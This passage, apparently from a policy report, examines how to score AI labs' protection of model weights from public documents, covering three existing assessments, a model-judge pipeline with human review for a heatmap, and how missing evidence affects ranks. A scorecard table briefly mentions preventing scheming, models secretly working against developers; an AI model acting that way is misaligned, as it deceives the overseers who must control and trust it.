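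The evidence sheets can also be incomplete. The entry on xAI's safeguards lists safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. It doesn't mention the company's claim, quoted by METR, that it is secure against motivated non-state attackers, so an expert relying on the entry alone would have missed it.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework. The sheets instead cite a set of Chinese industry commitments, under which companies should encrypt operational data and enforce access controls. The passage is about training and operational data, so it would not earn a point for weight security under the White House study's standard.

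### Missing evidence, second scorers and company replies

The three assessments differ most in what they do when they find nothing.

| | White House study | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do public documents show that the company did it? | Does the framework commit the company to it? | How good are the company's safety practices? |
| Evidence | The company's own publications | Safety frameworks | Public sources and a company survey |
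| Nothing found | 0 | Low or zero score | Each expert decides |
| What readers can check | Score, reason and source for each cell | Score, quotations and reasoning for each cell | The evidence and the averaged grades |

Stelling and colleagues score what companies' frameworks commit them to, so missing text counts as a missing commitment. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on involving internal auditors, and a framework that doesn't mention internal audit doesn't commit the company to one. The White House study also gives a zero when the text is missing, but it scores what companies have done, and a company may have acted without writing about it. A security grid needs to treat missing text differently for these two kinds of question. If a scorer reads a lab's whole framework and finds no mention of two-person approval, they can answer no to whether the framework promises it,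 but whether the lab has it remains unknown.

The Future of Life Institute's experts had no common rule for scoring missing information. When they graded companies' governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. So one expert can treat missing information as a failure while another treats it as a mildly good sign. This choice affects any total calculated from such scores, including the weighted table on AI Lab Watch, another website that rates labs.

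The White House researchers measured how often people disagree. Two of them scored all 480 cells independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then discussed the remaining 117. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but on a yes-or-no question two people can agree quite often by luck. Kappa, a measure of agreement between two scorers, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The final scores contain about 53 percent ones. If each scorer gave ones at that rate, they would agree by chance on about 50 percent of cells:

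kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

Researchers usually call a value like this moderate. It is only an estimate, because the two scorers' first scores may have contained a different share of ones. The scorers were still refining their criteria as they worked, and they attribute much of their disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Clearer indicators would probably have raised the figure. A model judge that disagrees with the final human scores in a tenth of cells may still do better than a second human scorer would.

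Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Averaging several experts' grades makes the result less dependent on any one expert, but it also hides disagreement. A company that gets a C from everyone looks the same as one that gets an A from half the panel and an F from the other half. Readers can use the quotations that Stelling and colleagues publish to judge whether a score is defensible, but not whether a second person would have given it independently.

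Only the Future of Life Institute included company replies in its evidence. It sent the nine companies a survey in April 2026, and the five that answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) are also the five highest-ranked. The replies may have helped them by filling gaps in the public record, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. But companies that take safety more seriously may be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't show that replying raised any company's grade by much.

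A survey is less promising for security than for other topics. The institute publishes the full responses, so a lab that doesn't disclose its defences for fear of helping attackers has the same reason not to disclose them in the survey. Any reply would also count only as the company's own claim.

Anthropic comes first in two of the three assessments and second in the White House study, but these results are not fully independent because all three draw on many of the same company publications. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute also took its indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel did only the grading. The agreement among the three assessments is therefore better evidence that Anthropic publishes a lot about safety than that its model weights are hard to steal.

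### Google DeepMind's objection

TIME reported in July 2025 that Google DeepMind objected that assessments of this kind miss much of its work. The company said this before the current versions of the three assessments above were published, but the same objection could be made to all three.

Scores based on public documents can understate a company's security. In the White House study, Google got zeros for a secure environment and for insider threat detection because the researchers found no clear information about either for its Gemini models. The researchers accept that a company may keep a commitment without publishing any evidence. They also list Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship at the end of 2024, although Google had released newer versions by then. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a control that Google DeepMind described elsewhere could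 not raise its score.

The scorers can answer more easily if Google DeepMind has described the missing work in public, because the company can name the document and they can check it and correct the score. This is easy where the scorers have published a reason for every score. It is harder with a panel's average grade, because outsiders can't tell which evidence would have changed it. The Future of Life Institute can at least reply that it invited companies to add information, and that Google DeepMind answered its 2026 survey.

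If the missing work is private, the scorers can't credit it without taking the company's word. They can fairly expect a public promise to come with some public evidence. But then a low score means the company has published little evidence, and the grid should label it that way.

The White House researchers also note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security, which they take as a sign that the others could disclose more without weakening their defences. This argument is convincing for brief statements such as "we have a programme to detect insider threats", which are of very little use to a thief. It is less convincing for the details that a stricter rubric needs, such as which copies of the weights a rule covers and who can override it in an emergency. An attacker would want those details too, so a lab might reasonably show them to an auditor but not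 to the public.

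## How does a language model turn public pages into a compliance heatmap?

Nobody appears to have published a heatmap in which language models score AI labs against a security standard. The closest pipelines (chains of automated steps) mostly score transparency, meaning how much a company discloses. A security heatmap could use most of the same steps.

Sima's *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (2025) introduced scorecards for AI models. *Introducing RiskRubric*, from project partner Harmonic Security, lists security as one of six categories and describes an automated leaderboard that draws on public documentation, metadata and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses). But RiskRubric grades models, so a good grade doesn't show how well the company behind a model protects that model's weights.

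*ReCon* (2026) tests how well eight language models can find gaps in organisations' cybersecurity policies. It uses the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security measures, and a consensus of human experts as the benchmark. An organisation can run such a tool on its complete policies, but outsiders can run it only on the parts that a lab publishes.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

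Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a fully automated pipeline that scores how completely developers document their AI models. They ran it on 50 models for less than $3 in total. For each model, the pipeline goes through a list of topics, such as training data and energy use, and does the following:

1. It writes search queries about the topic and sends them to the Perplexity Search API, an interface through which programs can search the web. The results come back as chunks of text with their sources.
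2. Three language models read the results independently, and each picks a label. "Detailed" means specific, substantive information, "Mentioned" means something superficial or vague, and "Absent" means nothing relevant.
3. The label that most of the three models chose becomes the result for that topic.
4. Fixed weights combine the topics into a score out of 100.

| Section | Weight | Examples of topics |
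|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Deception, hallucinations (confident false answers), red-teaming results |
| Critical risk | 20 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber risk, child safety |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture, version, release date |
| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Intended users, uses that are out of scope |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | What the model accepts and produces |
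| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Measures that reduce risk |

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent. Deception cost the 50 models the most, 148 points between them. The topic is worth four points per model, so the models lost 74 percent of the 200 points available. They lost 62 percent of the points for hallucinations and 58 percent of those for child safety.

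None of the Atlas's topics is about protecting model weights. "Cyber risk" appears beside chemical and biological weapons, so it probably concerns what a model could help attackers do. A lab could therefore get a perfect score without publishing anything about its own security.

Mamirov and colleagues leave out some details that another team would need to repeat the work. They write that there are 23 topics, but their table lists 36. They don't name the three models or explain what happens if each model picks a different label. They also don't say how many points "Mentioned" earns, which could change the results a lot. Suppose a model's documentation is "Detailed" on topics worth half the weight and "Mentioned" on the rest. It would score 50 percent if "Mentioned" earned nothing, 75 percent if it earned half the points and 100 percent if it earned all of them.

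### The Transparency Index and its search agent

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for evidence but left the scoring to people. The index gives 13 companies a yes or no on each of 100 indicators, including whether the developer discloses its measures against theft or unauthorised release of the model weights.

Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team did its own search for the information and also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent's prompt contained the indicator's definition, its detailed criteria and an example of a good disclosure. The agent could make up to ten searches per indicator, but only on the company's official sites. Its instructions were to open linked PDFs instead of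 relying on the snippets in search results. It returned a score of 0 or 1, its confidence, the evidence with web addresses, a list of what was missing and a justification.

The team didn't use the agent's scores. People reviewed everything it found, compared it with what they had found themselves and added the relevant parts to the companies' reports. Two team members then scored every indicator independently. The comparison with the team's own searches came out as follows, as averages per company:

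| Part of the index | Indicators | Agent missed information the team had | Agent found information the team lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 13 |

The agent found more information than the team for five of the six companies and the same amount for Alibaba. It did best where companies had scattered short pieces of information over many pages. It did worst on the resources used to build a model, and Wan and colleagues think this is because finding that information requires closely reading a few long documents. Public evidence about security is probably spread out in both ways, since a lab may describe some controls deep inside a long model report and others in a blog post. A security pipeline should therefore search widely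 and also read the main documents in full.

The people's mistakes were mostly missed passages. The agent missed some too, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, and telling the difference often took expert knowledge. In a security grid, the typical false positive would be a passage about protecting customers' data that a model mistakes for one about protecting model weights.

xAI did very differently in the two projects. It was among the leaders in the Atlas with about 80 percent, but it came joint last in the index with 14 points out of 100. The projects may have scored different xAI models, but they also asked different questions. The index devotes 34 of its 100 points to the resources behind a model, on which xAI discloses almost nothing, while the Atlas puts 45 percent of its weight on risks and safety tests. Both call the result transparency. People who build a security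 heatmap face the same choice of questions and weights, and no model judge can make up for a poor choice.

### Fixing the question and the date

A security heatmap can combine the Atlas's automated scoring with the index's human checks. The rest of this section shows how, using one cell for Lab D, a fictional company with fictional documents. The cell is for the indicator described earlier, two-person approval for reading or copying the full weights, which is scored from 0 (one person can read or copy them alone) to 3 (the system blocks every attempt without two approvals).

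The makers of the heatmap should settle the wording, the rubric and the cut-off date before any model searches. If they adjust a rubric after seeing the scores, they can easily favour a lab without meaning to. Labs often rewrite their documents, so a fair comparison needs every lab's documents from the same date. *ES-Trace* collected all its documents on a single day, 27 August 2026. Mamirov and colleagues offer a live dashboard, which is more up to date, but when a score changes, readers can't easily tell whether the company changed its documents or the search engine returned different pages. For Lab D, the cut-off is 1 December 2026.

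### Searching

A search for the standard's own wording will miss a lot, because companies describe the same thing in different words. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A language model is useful here because it can suggest many phrasings of one control. For Lab D, the queries might include:

- Lab D model weights two-person approval
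- Lab D multi-party authorisation to copy weights
- Lab D dual control for access to model checkpoints (saved copies of a model)
- Lab D employee copied model weights without approval

The last query searches for evidence against the lab. Without such queries, a pipeline will mostly collect what the lab wants people to read and will rarely find grounds for a score of 0.

The makers also have to decide which sites count. Wan and colleagues used only official company sources because other parties' accounts may be biased or unconfirmed. This works for an index of what companies disclose, but a security heatmap that grades outside verification needs other sources too, such as auditors, regulators, courts and established news organisations. Listing the sources in advance, too, helps keep the search equally wide for every lab.

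### Storing the pages

Web pages change and disappear, so the pipeline should save a copy of every page it reads, along with its address, publication date and download date. *ES-Trace* also records a checksum for each document, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. If a lab later disputes a quotation, the heatmap's makers can show which version the pipeline read.

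Following links matters as much as searching. *ES-Trace* first scored 26 models on their model cards alone, and they averaged 1.77 out of 5. When it added the documents the cards referred to, the average rose to 2.82, although the companies had published nothing new. In one case, another tool correctly listed a model's technical paper but reported the model's energy use as missing, even though the paper gave 131 megawatt-hours for training. A security pipeline could make the same mistake with a model report that covers weight security in one sentence and links to a longer policy.

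Each stored page also needs a label that identifies what it describes. *ES-Trace* found documents with evidence about the wrong model or version. For security, the label should at least distinguish the systems that hold the weights from the products that customers use.

The search for Lab D saves 34 pages. Three of them contain something about approval by two people:

- The lab's safety framework, from March 2026: "By the end of next year, our systems will reject every request to read or copy full weights, in any environment, until two people approve it."
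- The report on its newest model, from September 2026: "Our systems block any transfer of production weights to a new data centre until two security staff approve it."
- A help page for business customers: "Two administrators must approve changes to your organisation's settings."

### Extracting quotations

A language model then reads the stored pages and copies out every sentence relevant to the indicator, whether it supports or contradicts the control. Language models sometimes invent quotations, but an ordinary program can catch this by searching the stored file for the exact words. *ES-Trace* ran this check on 2,589 quotations and found all of them in the text the model had read.

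A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. The help page has the right words, "two" and "approve", but it's about customers' settings, so the pipeline should discard it. *ES-Trace* has some automatic checks for quotations that don't support their answers, such as those from a list of references. These checks changed only 6 of its 1,447 scores, but they catch only faults that a simple program can recognise, so the other quotations weren't necessarily good evidence.

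Long documents are another problem. To keep its prompts short, *ES-Trace* gives the model only the paragraphs of a technical paper that contain certain keywords, and the paragraph after each. The researchers acknowledge that this can miss passages that use other terms. A security heatmap covers far fewer documents than a survey of the whole industry, so a model can usually read each one in full.

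The pipeline should record the page number with each quotation. Model reports can run to hundreds of pages, and few readers will check a quotation without a page number. *Scope3Trace* (2026), which extracts greenhouse gas figures from companies' sustainability reports, links every figure to its page, whereas an earlier pipeline pointed only to the whole document.

### Grading the evidence

The evidence grade depends partly on who wrote the document. A simple rule can keep a lab's own pages from counting as outside verification. It can also give a news story that only repeats a lab's claim the same grade as the claim.

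Safety frameworks contain both promises and statements that a control is in place, so someone has to check the verb as well as the author to tell them apart. Lab D's framework uses "will reject", which is a promise, while its model report uses "block", which is a statement that the control is in place. A language model can sort most sentences like these, but some are ambiguous. For example, "our policy requires two approvals" might describe a working system or a document that nobody has acted on yet. The safest rule is to give an ambiguous sentence the lower grade.

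### Scoring with several models

Wan and colleagues gave the search and the scoring to one agent in one prompt, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell whether a wrong score came from missing a page or misreading it. *ES-Trace* separates search from scoring and breaks the scoring into five yes-or-no questions about each document. A language model answers them, giving a quotation for every yes, and a program, rather than the model, computes the score by counting the yeses before the first no.

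Three model judges can each receive the quotation from Lab D's model report, along with the indicator and the rubric for two-person approval. None of them sees the others' answers.

| Question about the quotation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must two people approve at least some reading or copying of the full weights? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the rule cover all reading and copying, on every copy? | No | No | Yes |
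| Does the system block anything less? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score that follows from the rubric | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The table shows where the judges disagree. Judge 3 misread a rule about moving production weights to a new data centre as a rule about all access. If the judges had returned only 2, 2 and 3, someone would have had to work this out from their explanations.

Published pipelines differ on how many judges to use. The Atlas uses three, and *ES-Trace* uses one, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. *ES-Trace* ran it at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words and therefore give mostly the same answer each time. When *ES-Trace* scored 230 items twice more, every answer that came back gave the same score as before. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a judge that misreads "production weights" once will probably misread it every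 time.

*LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist of what researchers should report when they use language models as judges. It covers the model's version, access date and settings, the prompt's structure, and how the final score was computed. It also covers whether a company controls the model and, if so, whether there is an open alternative. An open alternative matters for a yearly heatmap because a company can withdraw or change a model that it runs on its own servers, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the same judge again later.

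### Combining the scores

The Atlas takes a majority vote, which fails if three judges give three different answers. Scores from 0 to 3 have an order, so the makers can use the median instead, which matches the majority whenever two of the three judges agree and still gives a score when they all differ. For Lab D's model report, the median is 2.

Scored on its own, Lab D's framework gets a 3 from all three judges, because it covers every request in any environment and has the system enforce the rule. So the cell has two possible entries, "3 (promise)" from the framework and "2 (statement)" from the model report. A pipeline that combined scores and grades separately could take the higher score and the higher grade and show "3 (statement)", which no document supports. The pipeline therefore has to keep each score with the grade of the evidence behind it.

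*ES-Trace* gives each model the highest score that any of its documents earned, which makes sense for measuring how much evidence exists anywhere. In a security heatmap, this rule would let an ambitious promise hide a more modest description of what the lab does now. It seems better to show the entry with the strongest grade, which is "2 (statement)" for Lab D, and keep the promise in the record. But if an auditor confirmed a small part of a control, the cell would show only that part, even if the lab credibly described much more.

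The Atlas also adds its topic scores into one number per model. A security heatmap is probably better without a total, which would hide a lab's weak spots.

### Sending doubtful cells to a person

*AWARE-FX* (2026), which measures what companies disclose about protecting themselves against currency swings, can send records to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is low or the evidence is contradictory. Its published analysis covers only which cases the system would hold back for review, not how long reviewers would take or how often they would be right.

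For a security heatmap, a person should look at a cell if:

- the judges' scores differ
- a quotation fails the exact match
- two documents contradict each other
- the score is 0, because this tells the public that a lab lacks a control
- the search found nothing, because there is no quotation to check and someone should try a search by hand

A random sample of the remaining cells is worth checking too, since three models can agree on the same mistake.

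Lab D's cell meets the first condition. The reviewer opens page 41 of the model report and reads the sentence after the quotation: "Research copies follow a separate process." The rule doesn't cover every copy, so the score stays at 2. The judges couldn't have known this because they saw only the quotation. Sending them the surrounding paragraph as well would improve the pipeline.

A person may be able to check every score. Scoring ten labs on the 43 controls in the draft SL5 standard would produce 430 cells. At the Atlas's cost per topic, the models would score them for about a dollar, though reading whole documents would cost more. If a person spent five minutes on each cell, the review would take about 36 hours. That isn't much time for a document that might influence policy, and Wan and colleagues reviewed everything their agent found.

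The labs can catch further mistakes. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores and gave them a week for a first response. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher. Some companies may simply have argued well, but a rise of this size suggests that scorers miss a lot in a first draft. If Lab D replied by publishing a new page, that page would come after the cut-off date, so the heatmap's makers would need a rule for it, such as counting the page but marking the cell as updated.

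### The stored record and the colour

After the review, the record of Lab D's cell might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Two-person approval to read or copy full weights, rubric version 1 |
| Cut-off date | 1 December 2026 |
| Search | 9 queries, 34 pages saved |
| Main source | Lab D's model report, September 2026, page 41, with web address, download date and checksum |
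| Quotation | "Our systems block any transfer of production weights to a new data centre until two security staff approve it." |
| Evidence grade | Statement that the control is in place |
| Judges | Names, versions and settings of three models, with the full prompt |
| Judges' scores | 2, 2, 3 |
| Combined score | 2 |
| Human review | Confirmed 2. The next sentence exempts research copies |
| Other evidence | Safety framework, March 2026: 3 (promise) |
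| Evidence against | None found |
| Entry in the grid | 2 (statement) |

A coloured square shows almost none of this, so the published grid should let readers open the record behind each one. The colour can show the score, from light for 0 to dark for 3, and a letter in the square can show the evidence grade. Lab D would get a fairly dark square with an S for "statement".

Cells with no public evidence need a colour outside this scale, such as grey, so that they don't look like zeros. Cells where the software failed need a separate mark. In *ES-Trace*, the judge twice ran out of space before answering, and the researchers left those two scores blank. Recording such failures as zeros would make a software fault look like a security failure at the lab.

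## What does a cell with no evidence mean for a lab's score and rank?

A search may find no public evidence about a control because the lab lacks it, because the lab has it but hasn't written about it, or because the search missed a page. The control may also be pointless for that lab, for instance because the lab gives its model weights away. The makers of a heatmap can colour such a cell grey if they report only single cells. To add up scores or rank the labs, they have to choose how to count the grey cells, and that choice can determine which lab comes first.

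### Good reasons for secrecy

Even a lab that publishes a lot about its security leaves things out on purpose. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. The security measures include limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, controls on the software that staff can run, and "two-party authorization systems". The report lists these under the heading "Selected security measures", so Anthropic may well have other controls that it doesn't list. The White House study stopped before this report came out and had only weaker wording to go on.

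A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), is a redacted version of an internal report. Anthropic writes that the internal version has more detail on "information that could enable threat actors", proprietary matters and unfinished analyses. The document covers safeguards against misuse, not weight theft, but the first reason for redaction applies at least as strongly to the defences around the weights. The other two are ordinary business reasons, and an outsider can't tell which of the three explains a particular gap.

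Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Such a redaction should have its own mark in the grid, because it shows that the lab has written something on the subject that an official might one day read, although the hidden passage could describe a weak control as easily as a strong one.

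The same law makes some gaps more suspicious. It requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to describe their weight security in their frameworks, so omitting that description would be a bad sign. A description that didn't mention two-person approval would be a much weaker one.

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence too. Under SB 53, a lab must report the theft of a model's weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders might not learn of a theft even if a lab reported it.

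### When the weights are public

Some cells with no evidence should be marked "not applicable" and left out of the score. If a lab has published a model's weights, it protects nothing by requiring two people to approve each copy, limiting how fast the weights can be transferred out, or keeping them on isolated machines. Scoring these controls as zero penalises the lab for not guarding weights it chose to release. Giving it full marks, as the White House study's default points would, makes its security look excellent.

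But the label applies to a control for a particular model, not to the whole lab. A company that publishes its weights also has unreleased models, and a thief who took one could use it before the company had finished testing it or had decided against release. Someone could also tamper with the weights shortly before publication, which would affect everyone who downloads them. SB 53's focus on unreleased weights therefore seems about right. Staff screening, break-in tests and protection of research secrets also remain relevant.

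Leaving out controls that don't apply makes labs' totals harder to compare. Suppose 12 of 20 controls don't apply to a lab, and it has public evidence for 4 of the other 8. Its score of 50 percent is based on 8 controls, while a competitor's 50 percent may be based on all 20. It seems fairest to compare the two labs only on the 8 controls that apply to both.

Readers can also mistake "not applicable" for "no problem". Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, so its developer needs to test it for dangerous capabilities first. A lab that published every model immediately would have very few security failures in a grid, even though anyone could get its models, including people who would otherwise have tried to steal them. The grid therefore needs a visible note that a model's weights are public, next to the cells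 that no longer apply.

### How far silence should lower an estimate

For the remaining grey cells, the question is how likely the lab is to have the control given that nobody found any evidence of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives an answer if a scorer can supply three numbers:

- the prior, meaning the chance that the lab has the control before anyone looks for evidence
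- the disclosure rate, meaning how often labs that have the control say so in public
- the false-claim rate, meaning how often labs that lack the control say they have it

The formula is:

chance after silence = prior × (1 − disclosure rate) / [prior × (1 − disclosure rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-claim rate)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, a prior of 60 percent means that 600 have the control and 400 lack it. At a false-claim rate of 2 percent, 8 of the 400 falsely claim to have it and 392 are silent. The table shows what happens at two disclosure rates.

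| | 20% disclosure rate | 90% disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that have the control and are silent | 480 | 60 |
| Labs that lack the control and are silent | 392 | 392 |
| All silent labs | 872 | 452 |
| Share of silent labs that have the control | 55% | 13% |

A lab's silence about a control is strong evidence that the control is missing if nearly every lab that has it says so, but weak evidence if few do. In a made-up example of the weak case, silence lowers the probability that a lab has the control only from 60 to 55 percent. A single rule for all cells with no evidence therefore can't be right. Labs that screen their staff may disclose this fairly often, because it reveals little of use to an attacker. They probably disclose the exact limit on outgoing data much less often, because knowing it would help an attacker plan.

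Nobody seems to know the real disclosure rates for labs' security controls. To measure one, a researcher would need to know which labs have a control but don't disclose it, and outsiders can't see that. An auditor with access to several labs could calculate the rate for each control and publish it without naming any lab. Until then, a scorer can check whether the conclusion holds under both a low and a high assumed rate.

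The calculation above also assumes that the search finds every disclosure. Suppose labs that have the control disclose it 90 percent of the time, but the pipeline finds only 70 percent of disclosures. It then finds evidence for 63 percent of the 600 labs that have the control, so 222 of them appear silent instead of 60. (It also misses 2 or 3 of the 8 false claims.) The estimated chance that an apparently silent lab has the control rises from 13 percent to 36 percent. A search that misses disclosures therefore makes a grey cell weaker evidence that the lab lacks the control. A second search by hand is worthwhile mainly for controls that labs usually disclose.

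False claims matter more for the coloured cells than for the grey ones. At a 20 percent disclosure rate, 120 labs truthfully claim the control and 8 falsely claim it, so about 94 percent of the labs that claim the control actually have it. If the false-claim rate were 10 percent instead of 2, there would be 40 false claims and that share would drop to 75 percent, while the share of silent labs that have the control would only rise from 55 to 57 percent. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which should discourage lies. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab that is honestly mistaken about its own systems is unlikely to be penalized.

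### 857 releases, 813 of them silent

The largest recent count of silence concerns safety tests, not security. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. For nine of them the result was available by the time of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. (That leaves 13 releases which are in neither group, and the article doesn't explain them.)

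Developers may have privately tested the 813 models that have no published results. The 3.6 percent figure would result if they had tested every model and published one result in 28, or if they had tested only 3.6 percent of the models and published everything. If they had tested 60 percent, they would have published results for 6 percent of the tested models, and the lack of a published result for any one model would lower the estimated chance that it was tested only from 60 to about 59 percent. We can't tell from the count alone which of these cases is true, but it does show that the public can't check the safety testing of most of these models. That is a reasonable complaint even if every test took place.

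Whether a cell counts as having no evidence also depends on how strict the rule for evidence is. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news report on the same study, explains that SemiAnalysis accepted only specific published results tied to a particular version of a model. The results could cover harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company tests its models would not have qualified. This rule is sensible for counting test results. In a security grid, an equivalent rule would mean that many vague statements no longer counted as evidence, so readers need to know how strict the rule was.

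Some cells have no evidence only because the lab has not published its results yet. Antipov reports that 16 models got results after their release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. A heatmap that covered each model on its launch day would therefore have had more grey cells than one made a year later for the same companies. For new models, it would help to show how long the lab has had to publish. Large developers covered by SB 53 can't cite lack of time, because the law requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model.

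### A range instead of a score

Bayes' rule needs numbers that nobody has. A scorer who doesn't want to guess them can still say how low and how high a lab's true score could be. Take two new fictional labs, each scored on 20 controls that count equally:

- Lab A shows 8 controls, lacks 2 and is silent on 10.
- Lab B shows 11 controls, lacks 6 and is silent on 3.

If Lab A has none of the 10 controls it is silent on, its true score is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. If it has all of them, its score is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The same reasoning puts Lab B between 55 and 70 percent. Lab A's range contains the whole of Lab B's, so the evidence doesn't settle which is better. Any single number for each lab will nevertheless produce a ranking:

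| How the scorer treats silent cells | Lab A | Lab B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As zeros | 40% | 55% | B |
| As 13% likely to have the control | 47% | 57% | B |
| As 55% likely to have the control | 68% | 63% | A |
| Leaves them out of the total | 80% | 65% | A |
| As full points | 90% | 70% | A |

Counting cells with no evidence as zero rewards Lab B for being open, even though scorers have evidence of three times as many missing controls at Lab B as at Lab A. Leaving those cells out lets a lab raise its score by not disclosing what it does badly. The two labs tie if each cell with no evidence has a 3 in 7 chance (about 43 percent) of being a control the lab actually has. With the prior and false-claim rate used earlier, that happens at a disclosure rate of 51 percent. Someone who thinks labs disclose more of their controls than that should rank B first, and someone who thinks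 they disclose less should rank A first.

This makes the strong assumption that every cell with no evidence is equally likely to have an undisclosed control. Lab A's 10 empty cells could all come from one decision by its lawyers to say nothing about security, in which case they are weak evidence about any single control. Lab B discloses most things, so its 3 empty cells may be more worrying.

Score ranges can still support a partial ranking. A third lab that showed 15 controls, lacked 4 and was silent on 1 would score between 75 and 80 percent. It would certainly beat Lab B, which can't score above 70, but it might not beat Lab A. A fair grid would therefore place the third lab above Lab B and leave the rest of the order open. The ranges also show how much more evidence would settle the order of Labs A and B. Lab A would certainly be ahead if it showed 7 more controls, and certainly behind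 if it turned out to lack 8 of the 10 it is silent on.

Real ranges are likely to be wider than these, because public evidence that a lab lacks a control is rare. In the White House study, for example, the 17 percent average for weight security is the bottom of a range that goes up to 100 percent, because none of the zeros rested on evidence that a control was missing. The true score could even be below the bottom of the range if a lab's claims are false, since the scoring assumes they are true.

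### What the weights do

So far every control has counted equally. Most published scorecards give some rows more weight than others, which can change how much security counts toward the total. One example is AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining in September 2025. In July 2025 it scored seven companies on seven categories. Anthropic came first with 27 percent overall, followed by Google DeepMind with 21 percent and OpenAI with 17 percent.

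| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Largest effect on the gap between any two companies' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 11.9 points |
| Preventing scheming (models that secretly work against their developers) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 1.3 points |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 9.5 points |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 1.4 points |
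| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0.6 points |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 2.8 points |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 1.6 points |

Google DeepMind led on security, scheming and planning but was still six points behind overall. The last column is the gap between the row's highest and lowest scores among all seven companies, multiplied by the row's weight. Security and safety research had similar weights, 12 and 14 percent, but safety research could separate two companies by 9.5 points and security by only 0.6, because every company scored between 0 and 5 percent on security. A row's influence on a ranking depends on how much the labs differ in that row as well as on its weight, so a reader who saw "12 percent" might greatly overestimate how much security mattered.

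Changing the weights moderately, a useful check for any scorecard, would not have changed the leader. With equal weights, Anthropic would have scored about 26 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Google DeepMind would not have taken first place until security carried about 79 percent of the total weight, with the other rows reduced in proportion. But someone who wanted to know which company best protected its model weights should have looked at the security row, not the total.

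The security row measured whether companies were preparing to protect weights and code from the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. That standard is close to RAND's SL5, which helps explain why no company scored above 5 percent. It also applies to future models, so a zero can be fair even for a company that gives away the weights of its current ones. A different judgement on one or two criteria might have reversed Google DeepMind's two-point lead.

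AI Lab Watch weighted each category partly by its importance for safety and partly by how much signal its criteria gave. Public evidence about security is poor, so a scorer using this method might give security a low weight for that reason alone, and readers could take that to mean security is unimportant. It seems better to base the weight only on importance and to show the poor evidence as a wide range of possible scores.

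AI Lab Watch described its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing in the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the table. One reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100 percent, 50 percent or 37 percent meant. Someone who had helped design the site responded to the general criticism by saying that the numbers help people find the interesting content. That is a good reason to put numbers in a table that people explore, but a weaker reason to rank companies by their totals.

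### Adding up scores and choosing colours

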